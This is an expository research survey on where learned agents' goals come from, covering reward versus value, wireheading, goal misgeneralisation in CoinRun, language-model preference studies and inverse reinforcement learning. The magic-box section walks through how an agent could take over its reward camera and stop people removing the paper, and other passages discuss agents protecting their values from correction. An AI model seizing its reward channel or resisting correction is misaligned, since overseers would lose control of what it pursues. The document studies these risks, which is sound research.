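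Byrnes wrote in a 2021 post that the value function was bound to be misaligned with the reward function because the two take different inputs. Abram Demski objected in the comments that nobody wants them to be equal. If an agent is rewarded for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Demski considers a value function correct when it solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model, or ideally for the reward function and the actual world. Byrnes accepted the correction and changed the post to compare the value function with the sum of rewards.

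Demski is right about the standard for judging values, because the Bellman equation has only one solution and so determines which values are correct. But Byrnes is right about what drives behaviour, at least in agents that plan when they act. The robot still waits in the corridor even though the corridor is now worth 0 and the robot's value function therefore fails the equation.

The remaining disagreement is whether a value is more like a belief or a desire. If the 5 is an estimate of future reward, it is a mistake. If it is the robot's goal, it can differ from what the hospital wants, but it can't be mistaken. One way to decide is to see whether the robot protects the value when reward could correct it. If the robot starts learning again, each update multiplies the corridor's value by 0.9 and the robot does nothing to prevent this, so the 5 looks like an estimate. Someone who takes disulfiram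 is protecting a value from correction, which looks much more like having a goal. Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their values too, as people do when they leave their phone across the room to avoid checking it.

In *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (2021), Byrnes pictures a value function with millions of entries, one of which might read "Entry #5892748 has value +3.52" in the context of some other numbered entry. Demski also doubted that a neural network would store a separate value for each concept, and thought it more likely that the network would compute one value from the whole modelled state. Byrnes replied that the argument requires only that "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" and "she is writing down funny symbols" can have different values even when the camera image is the same. Either way, a researcher who knows that the goal is in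 the value function still has to work out what its numbers refer to.

### What a high reward is evidence of

Demski's standard requires a reward for every state in the world model, but the agent has only the rewards it has received so far. Different value functions can fit that history and still disagree about new situations. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If the agent has been caught every time it lied, both penalties would have produced the same rewards. The agent may also attribute a reward to the wrong cause. Byrnes recalls a psychologist who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, when she was coming down with the flu.

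Almost any reward signal has one ambiguity of this kind. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude either that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward perfectly, so ordinary experience cannot favour either one.

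The agent can distinguish the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box reads 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. If the act of holding up the paper doesn't itself reduce the reward, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, which is more than 0.6 even without counting the value of anything the agent might learn. The agent then receives a reward of 1, because the reward does pass through the camera. This rules out the box hypothesis, so the agent now gets the most reward by keeping the paper in place and stopping anyone from removing it. Researchers use the term wireheading for an agent taking control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to encourage.

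Cohen and colleagues state that the argument assumes the agent can think of both hypotheses, explores rationally, can run the test with little downside, and does not start with a strong bias towards the box. The assumption about bias is the easiest to question, since nobody knows what biases a very capable network would have. The argument also depends on where the goal sits. The agent in the example aims at future reward, whatever turns out to cause it, so its goal is definite and only the cause of the reward is unidentified. Byrnes's agent instead uses its current value function to judge the plan to hold up the paper. If that function assigns high value to the state of the world and none to what the camera records, the agent may never run the test. Byrnes points out that some people are hedonists and others are not, although all learned from rewards.

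Demski accepted this but still called the situation "a big mess", because designers have no obvious way to provide evidence that would rule out the wireheading interpretation. More rewards would not help, since a value function that assigns value to the reward signal itself fits any history of rewards. Demski suggested that agents should learn from other kinds of feedback as well.

### Scoring the signal or scoring the world

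Designers can instead try to settle what the agent's goal is in the planner's criterion. For Everitt and Hutter, the utility function of a standard reinforcement learning agent is the return, the discounted sum of its reward signals, which the agent perceives along with camera images and other observations. The designer's true utility function, by contrast, applies to states of the world. To compare the two, Everitt and Hutter take the expected true utility given everything the agent has done and perceived. They define misalignment as the average gap between this and the agent's own utility, after putting both on the same scale.

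In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the sum of signals with a utility function that the agent itself applies to its whole history of actions and observations. Dewey called such an agent an observation-utility maximiser. Suppose the robot's reward comes from a scanner that reads a barcode on each parcel, and the robot could scan a photocopy of the barcode a hundred times without leaving the corridor. An agent that maximises the signal would expect a total reward of 500 from this plan and carry it out. An observation-utility agent applies its own function to the imagined history, in which it never delivers a parcel, and can give the plan 0. It would also gain nothing by rewriting its utility function to return huge numbers, because it judges that plan with its current function.

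A badly written utility function could still be exploited. If it gives a high score whenever the camera shows a parcel in the ward, the robot can get that score by hanging a photograph in front of the camera. Bill Hibbard's *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012) therefore proposes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the states in the model. A robot that remembers hanging up a photograph will infer that the ward is empty. Dewey's function could in principle include the same inference, since it also takes the whole history as input, but in Hibbard's version the inference is part of building the world model.

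Both designs need someone to supply the utility function. For Hibbard's agent, the designers have to describe in advance something that the agent can later recognise in a model it has not yet learned. Demski, who prefers observation-utility agents, told Byrnes that learning the reward function is "asking for trouble", and that writing it by hand is too. Byrnes thinks that the agent in *My AGI Threat Model* already belongs on the utility side, because its current value function does the scoring, and reward acts as an external process that "edits the utility function" from time to time. This removes the automatic incentive to wirehead, but it does not ensure that the edits produce a utility function anyone wanted, and it gives an agent that understands the editing process a reason to interfere with it.

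### When the world model's concepts change

A utility function over modelled states works only while the model keeps those states. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what an agent should do with its goal when it replaces its model with a better one. An ontology here is the set of things or states that a model contains. The old utility function is not defined for the new model's states.

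De Blanc's proposal is to look for a translation between the two models. For each new state s, it gives the probability q(s′ | s) that s corresponds to the old state s′, and the agent chooses these probabilities so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both models. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = Σ q(s′ | s) · U_old(s′)

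Suppose the delivery robot assigns utility 5 to having its parcel in the ward and 0 to having it anywhere else. It then learns that the "ward" is a nurses' station and a linen store, with a lobby in front that it had sometimes classed as ward and sometimes as corridor. If both rooms behave as the old ward did, each gets a utility of 5. If the lobby corresponds to the ward with probability 0.6 and to the corridor with probability 0.4, its utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. The robot has a definite goal again, but it values leaving medicine in the linen store as much as handing it to a nurse, because the translation depends on how states behave and the hospital cared about the ward for a different reason.

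This complicates the earlier claim that the robot's goal was definite because its designers had written it down. The table had a number for every state in the robot's world model, but nothing in the robot determined what its goal would be once it could tell the linen store from the nurses' station. The goal was determinate relative to one world model. Adding de Blanc's rule would make it determinate across some changes of model, but a different rule would give the robot a different goal.

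More abstract goals have the same problem. Byrnes imagines an agent whose goal is "Do what I want you to do", and which at first models its programmer as a single rational being. Later it learns that the programmer has contradictory wishes that vary with context, and a brain made of neurons. It is then no longer clear what the words of the goal refer to. This could happen years after deployment, after people have come to trust the agent. Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of carrying a concept over sensibly into a changed picture of the world. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the examples of "mass" after the discovery of special relativity and "hot dog" for someone shown an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread.

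Byrnes suggests making the agent conservative, an idea partly inspired by Armstrong's work. When the agent's motivations conflict over a plan, it should drop the plan and look for one that they all favour. If it finds none, it should do nothing or ask for guidance. Byrnes calls this "a very sketchy intuitive proposal" and worries that fifty muddled motivations might all favour the same bad plan.

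### Agents with no separate world model

So far, the world model has been a component that designers built in. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned one, however it was built. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "reach this state, then that one", and chooses actions based on the goal and its history. A goal's depth n is the number of steps it lists. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The proof applies when the environment has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in.

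The proof reconstructs those probabilities by giving the agent choices. Allow the delivery robot to drive back to the dock, so that it can try the sticking door again and again. Then give it this goal: either start by turning left and have the door open at most k times in the next 50 attempts, or start by turning right and have it open more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. For small k a competent robot turns right and for large k it turns left. If the door opens 80% of the time, an optimal robot switches at k = 40, and 40/50 gives back the probability of 0.8. In general the error in a recovered probability P is at most

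√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The door goal has depth 101, because each attempt takes two steps and the opening turn takes one. With a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error is about 0.06. The bound shrinks as goals get longer, even for an agent that usually fails, so long-range competence requires an accurate model. Rare events are an exception, since the error can be large compared with a very small probability. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are also an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

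*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to partially observable environments. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser bound. The paper also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals that combine a great many alternatives.

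*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation of the transition probabilities. They show that an agent "contains" one in the sense that someone who can query its policy can compute it. They do not show that the agent stores it in a separate component or plans by consulting it. An agent designed as model-free could pass their test without having anything that corresponds to MuZero's reward model or search.

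The theorem also does not locate a goal in the agent. Richens and colleagues describe it as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The experimenter supplies the goals. An agent that can pursue any of them on request knows enough about the world to serve many different reward functions, so its knowledge is not enough to determine which of them, if any, it would pursue without instructions.

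## What goals trained agents turn out to have

An agent that has a goal of its own normally gets it from training, which can reward only what the agent does in the situations it meets there. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Suppose the coin is always against the wall at the far right. An agent whose goal is to get the coin, one whose goal is to touch the wall, and one that just runs right will all earn 10 on every level. More levels of this kind would not distinguish them, because the learning algorithm uses only the rewards. The agents' behavior would differ if somebody moved the coin.

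Something other than reward must therefore select among these goals. Candidates include the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, how easily the network learns each feature of the screen, and what the agent learned earlier. Researchers call such influences inductive biases. The trained agent's goal may still be fully determinate, even though the rewards alone did not determine it.

### Whether agents aim at reward

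One more goal fits every training history, which is to get reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will not usually have this goal. The argument rests on what reward does inside a learning algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each action changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

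where α is a small step size, G is the return that followed, and the last term is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. Reward enters only as a multiplier. A high return strengthens whatever computation produced the action, such as "open ground on the right, so run right". Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone to want it.

Turner's argument that agents do not automatically aim at reward is weaker for model-based agents. MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards, so its planner maximises the reward its model predicts. Critics also argue that as training becomes more varied, every other goal will eventually lose the agent some reward, while an agent that understands its training and aims at reward never loses any. The magic-box argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne has this structure. Turner replies that an update can strengthen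 the pursuit of reward only after the agent has begun to pursue it, and by then the agent may care about other things. This reply makes it doubtful that agents aim at reward automatically, but it does not show that a capable agent never will, so experiments are needed to find out what agents learn to pursue.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. The coin still had some influence on the agents, since they missed it somewhat less often than they would have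 if it had been invisible.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, because running to the end of those levels no longer guaranteed the reward. The variation has to break the link between the reward and whatever usually coincides with it. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agents to run well but not where to run. Weakening the link slightly is not always enough. Agents trained in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner, and they still relied on location when the cheese was placed anywhere in a region around the corner, unless that region was quite large.

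An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the rewarded goal. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of them. Keys may have been easier to learn about because they came earlier and more often than the reward.

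Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agents had an actor and a critic. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. To distinguish "move right" from "reach the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but each of the 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The same training had thus given the agent's actor and critic different substitutes for the coin. "Move right" describes what this agent does, because the actor chooses its actions. A planner that relied on the same critic would have had reason to stop at the wall.

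### Preferences that training did not require

Moving one coin distinguishes between only a few possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested far more by giving agents choices between objects they had never had to choose between.

Brown and Young's agents learned from images of small mazes, each containing one goal object. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of -0.1. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which could be any of the eight red or black ones, giving another 96 agents and 108 in all. For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible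 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

The agents could have chosen at random, or preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young checked whether one score per object could account for their choices, with the probability of choosing A over B equal to

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

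Under the Boltzmann-rational rule for two options, the difference between their scores determines how often an agent picks each. The rule is demanding because if an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it must pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average is for a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with an additional, unrewarded object in the maze.

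The 108 agents trained without such distractors also valued features in regular patterns. They usually valued shape more than colour. Of all the features, they valued crosses most and black, which was also the colour of the walls, least. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained little. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

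Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value is

v = φ · S w

where φ is a list of ten ones and zeros that records the object's colour and shape. S is a fixed table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another. With only the goal object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability σ(v). Training raises this probability by gradient ascent, with a bonus of strength τ for keeping some randomness, and the changes stop when v = 1/τ. Since the fitted τ is about 0.70, the value of a training goal levels off at about 1.43.

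This limit explains the weak preference for crosses. If red already has a high value from the first stage, a red cross starts near the limit, so the cross can gain little. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The following values come from the fitted S and τ, assuming that w starts at zero and that each stage runs until the changes stop.

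| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The second stage barely changes the value of diamonds because no diamond is present to push it down.

The model has 57 fitted quantities for all 298 agents. Its average error, the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, is 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting that every outcome is equally likely and 0.092 for fitting a separate score for every object and agent. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance. A version that ignored the first stage had a considerably higher error of 0.204. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well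 as the full model, so order matters less overall than the individual examples suggest.

The results are good evidence that training can produce roughly coherent preferences that the reward didn't require. They don't show that each agent has one goal at every level of detail. We can infer from a score that an agent ranks crosses above rings, but not whether its goal is to reach crosses, to reach a particular pattern of pixels, or to end an episode in which every step is penalized. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each sequence of goals. Agents don't always favor shape over color. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Even in Brown and Young's mazes, the agent that trained only on a red diamond favored red things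 over diamonds. Nobody knows yet whether such regularities hold in much larger systems with many stages of training.

### Looking for goals inside agents

Behaviour alone may not distinguish a goal from a collection of habits, so some researchers look inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a model-free agent with no built-in planner. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to read planning-related concepts from the agent's internal activity, and saw plans form there. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Its learned method resembled a search that works forward from the present and backward from the end at the same time. The plans appeared at the same point in training as the agent's ability to perform better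 when given extra time to compute.

An agent can therefore acquire a planner through training, which further blurs the line between model-free and model-based agents. But researchers can find an agent's plan without finding its goal. The object of Sokoban is always the same, so the goal could be built into the way the agent searches, with no separate representation that a researcher could replace.

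In another experiment, researchers tried to find and change the goals of a network of about five million parameters that played Craftax. In this simple survival game, players gather resources, fight monsters and make tools. Probes could predict the agent's likely goal from its internal activity, but probes that used only the game's observations did just as well, so the first probes' success was no evidence of an internal goal. Using the probes' results to push the agent's activity towards another goal did not redirect it either.

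Changing the weights worked better. The experimenters made copies of the agent and trained each one further on a single task, such as hunting cows. They then transferred between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights back into the original agent, which was enough to make it perform the task as well as the trained copy. The experimenters' interpretation was that these weights seemed to strengthen reflexes tied to the task, and they saw no sign of a general planner that they could direct toward any goal. This leaves open whether the agent had a goal at all, since a large enough set of reflexes can look purposeful in familiar surroundings.

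### The preferences of language models

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, which makes it possible to compare outcomes that would never fit in a maze. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

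P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved with scale, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

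Much of the criticism concerned how Mazeika and colleagues questioned the models. The models had to choose between two outcomes and could not answer that the two cannot be ranked, so the method partly imposes completeness. Some models tended to choose whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders and interpreted this tendency as indifference, while critics saw it as a sign that superficial features dominated the answers. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker when critics reworded the question. In further experiments by the original team, the exchange rates were much closer to one to one when models reasoned before answering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models' economic choices were coherent about the economic content but sensitive to irrelevant features of the question.

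Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The models ranked the versions correctly 97% of the time when they compared them with each other. But when they compared them with an unrelated statement, the win rate rose or stayed level through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average. Larger models did not do consistently better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41%, the smaller Mini 54% and the smallest, Nano, 25%. Reasoning raised all three scores.

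The test is strict, since one small dip among seven points counts as a failure, even though the win rates closely followed a rising or falling trend. It can also be too lenient, because a win rate that never changes passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curve was nearly flat. Still, the results show that a good fit to one fixed set of outcomes does not guarantee coherent choices when the outcomes change.

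Inconsistent choices could also come from a model switching between several coherent rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, statistical tests showed that no single ranking with independent noise could produce the pattern of choices. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

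Some models, however, needed only one ranking for a given task. Gemma 4 31B effectively had one for the runaway car and about three for jokes. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the many people whose text and feedback shaped the models. That may be right about moral dilemmas, but OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for city populations, which have correct answers and involve no obvious clash of values. Multiple rankings can therefore also reflect uncertain knowledge or different ways of guessing. If a model switches between rankings, a single utility function averages over them and may describe none of them well.

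Even coherent preferences may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman measured the preferences of seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges unaware of the promise preferred the work done for a highly valued outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. A promise to fund something harmful made the work worse.

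This is some evidence against the view that the fitted utilities are goals, since an agent's goals should affect what it does to achieve them. It isn't conclusive, because a model may always try its best on a writing task or may not believe the sponsor is real. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoided the second problem by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They found stable preferences, including one against tedious work, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. A model can thus have a consistent preference about what to do next without working harder for a distant outcome it says it prefers.

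### How hard a model pursues a given goal

Most of the time, a language model gets its goal from a user. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue such a goal. Their score is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return at full ability − random return)

If random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A model with weak abilities can score 1 if it does as well as they permit, so this measure differs from ordinary task performance and from the MEG score of MacDermott and colleagues.

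Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's full ability by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. They first recorded the model's errors when its only job was to measure a block, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouragement in the prompt closed only part of the gap. The models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general tendency of each model. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on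 models released in 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to be brief or to finish quickly, and such a model would score low because it was pursuing another goal. The method also assumes that models give the small tasks their full effort. If they don't, the method underestimates their abilities and makes them look more goal-directed than they are.

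In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to its performance. Probes of its internal activity recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and its actions were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that looked like mistakes could therefore be sensible given where the map placed the agent, which behavioural tests alone would not show.

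When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. The CoinRun researchers' maze agents also collected useless keys, but their training had made keys a reliable step towards reward. GPT-OSS-20B was instructed only to reach the goal square, so its tendency to pick up keys must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the many texts and games in which a key is worth picking up.

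## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and how much stays ambiguous

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun had a few possible goals in mind and built tests to distinguish between them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts without such a list and searches all reward functions for those that would produce the observed behaviour. There are usually infinitely many, even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Some differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour, but others would lead to different behaviour if the environment changed.

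### Ng and Russell's optimality conditions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the agent's whole policy π, and who assumes that π is optimal. The reward R(s) depends only on the state. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition from the Bellman equation. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison between actions, and π is optimal exactly when

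Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every state s and action a

where V is the value function of π. With the policy fixed, V is a linear function of the rewards. The conditions are therefore linear inequalities, and standard software can solve them.

Take the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, and suppose that it always chooses "go". Let d, c and w be the rewards for each step spent in the dock, the corridor and the ward. Working through the inequalities gives two conditions:

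w ≥ c and d ≤ 0.1c + 0.9w

A reward of 1 in the ward and 0 elsewhere satisfies both. So does a reward of −1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere, so the robot may like the ward or only dislike the dock. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a general form of this example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

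The all-zero reward also satisfies both conditions, as it would for any policy in any environment, because it makes every action equally good. Fitting the behaviour is therefore not enough to determine the reward, so Ng and Russell added a rule that selects, from the rewards that fit, those under which the observed action beats the next-best action by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule assigns 1 to the ward and −1 to both the dock and the corridor. Only the rule singles out this reward, since the robot's behaviour is equally consistent with the other two.

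### Maximum-entropy IRL

An agent that always picks the best action shows only which action is best. An agent that sometimes picks worse ones also shows how much worse they are, if the observer knows how its choices depend on value. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for varying its choices, the second of the two explanations that Kang gives for noisy choice. If the bonus has weight 1, the probability of an action is

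π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), where V(s) = log Σ exp( Q(s, a′) )

and Q solves the smoothed Bellman equation. If a nurse leaves the dock 87% of the time, leaving must be worth log(0.87 / 0.13), or about 1.9, more than staying.

In the most common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of deliveries and the number of steps spent charging. The algorithm then works as follows:

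1. Guess the weights θ.
2. Solve the smoothed Bellman equation to find the policy that an agent with these weights would follow.
3. Work out how much of each feature this policy would collect on average, and how much the demonstrator collected.
4. Raise the weight of every feature that the demonstrator collected more of, and lower the others: θ ← θ + α · (φ_demonstrated − φ_predicted), where α is a small step size.
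5. Repeat from step 2 until the totals match.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) treats the same procedure as a search for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible policy. With unlimited data, this gives the same answer as choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The paper proves that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But this measure of error ignores changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same, and no number of demonstrations would reduce the error in those directions.

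### Bayesian IRL

Both methods so far end with a single reward function. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate. It starts with a prior P(R) and applies Bayes' rule to a whole series of choices. For Boltzmann-rational choices, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with Ramachandran and Amir's work of 2007, the posterior after observing the state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · Π [ exp(β · Q⋆(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(β · Q⋆(sᵢ, a′)) ]

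where the product runs over the observations and Q⋆ is the optimal Q-function under R. The earlier example with the nurse was one step of this calculation, and two more choices of "go" would raise the probability that the ward wants deliveries from 0.85 to above 0.99.

With more than a few candidates, the exact calculation is impractical because each candidate needs its own Q⋆. Programs therefore draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, which shows the remaining ambiguity in a way that a single best guess cannot. If two reward functions predict the same behaviour in every state, each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior, however many observations there are.

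### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Three kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of all policies as it was.

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 2 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the delivery robot now receives 1.8 for reaching the corridor, 3 instead of 5 for the delivery, and −0.2 for each step it waits in the corridor. A robot that goes straight to the ward collects 1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5, the same as the 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 it collected under the old reward. When the added terms are summed along any route, each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant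 to every reward is a special case. It leaves the order unchanged here because the task never ends, whereas histories differ in length in Bowling and colleagues' setting.

Successor-state redistribution moves reward between the possible results of one action. If an action can lead to several states, the observer can raise the reward for one result and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same:

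Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′)

Rewards for results that never happen can take any value at all.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

How much an observer can learn then depends on the behavioural model:

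| Observed behaviour | What remains open | What it suffices for in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised, with a known noise level | shaping and redistribution | ranking all policies |
| The same, with an unknown noise level | shaping, redistribution and scaling | ranking all policies |
| Optimal, with every tied action shown | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | finding an optimal policy |

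If the noise level is unknown, an observer can't determine the scale of the rewards, because a careless agent with strong preferences can behave just like a careful agent with weak ones. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten gives the same choices. Optimal behaviour leaves the reward much more ambiguous, because the observer never learns how much worse the rejected actions are.

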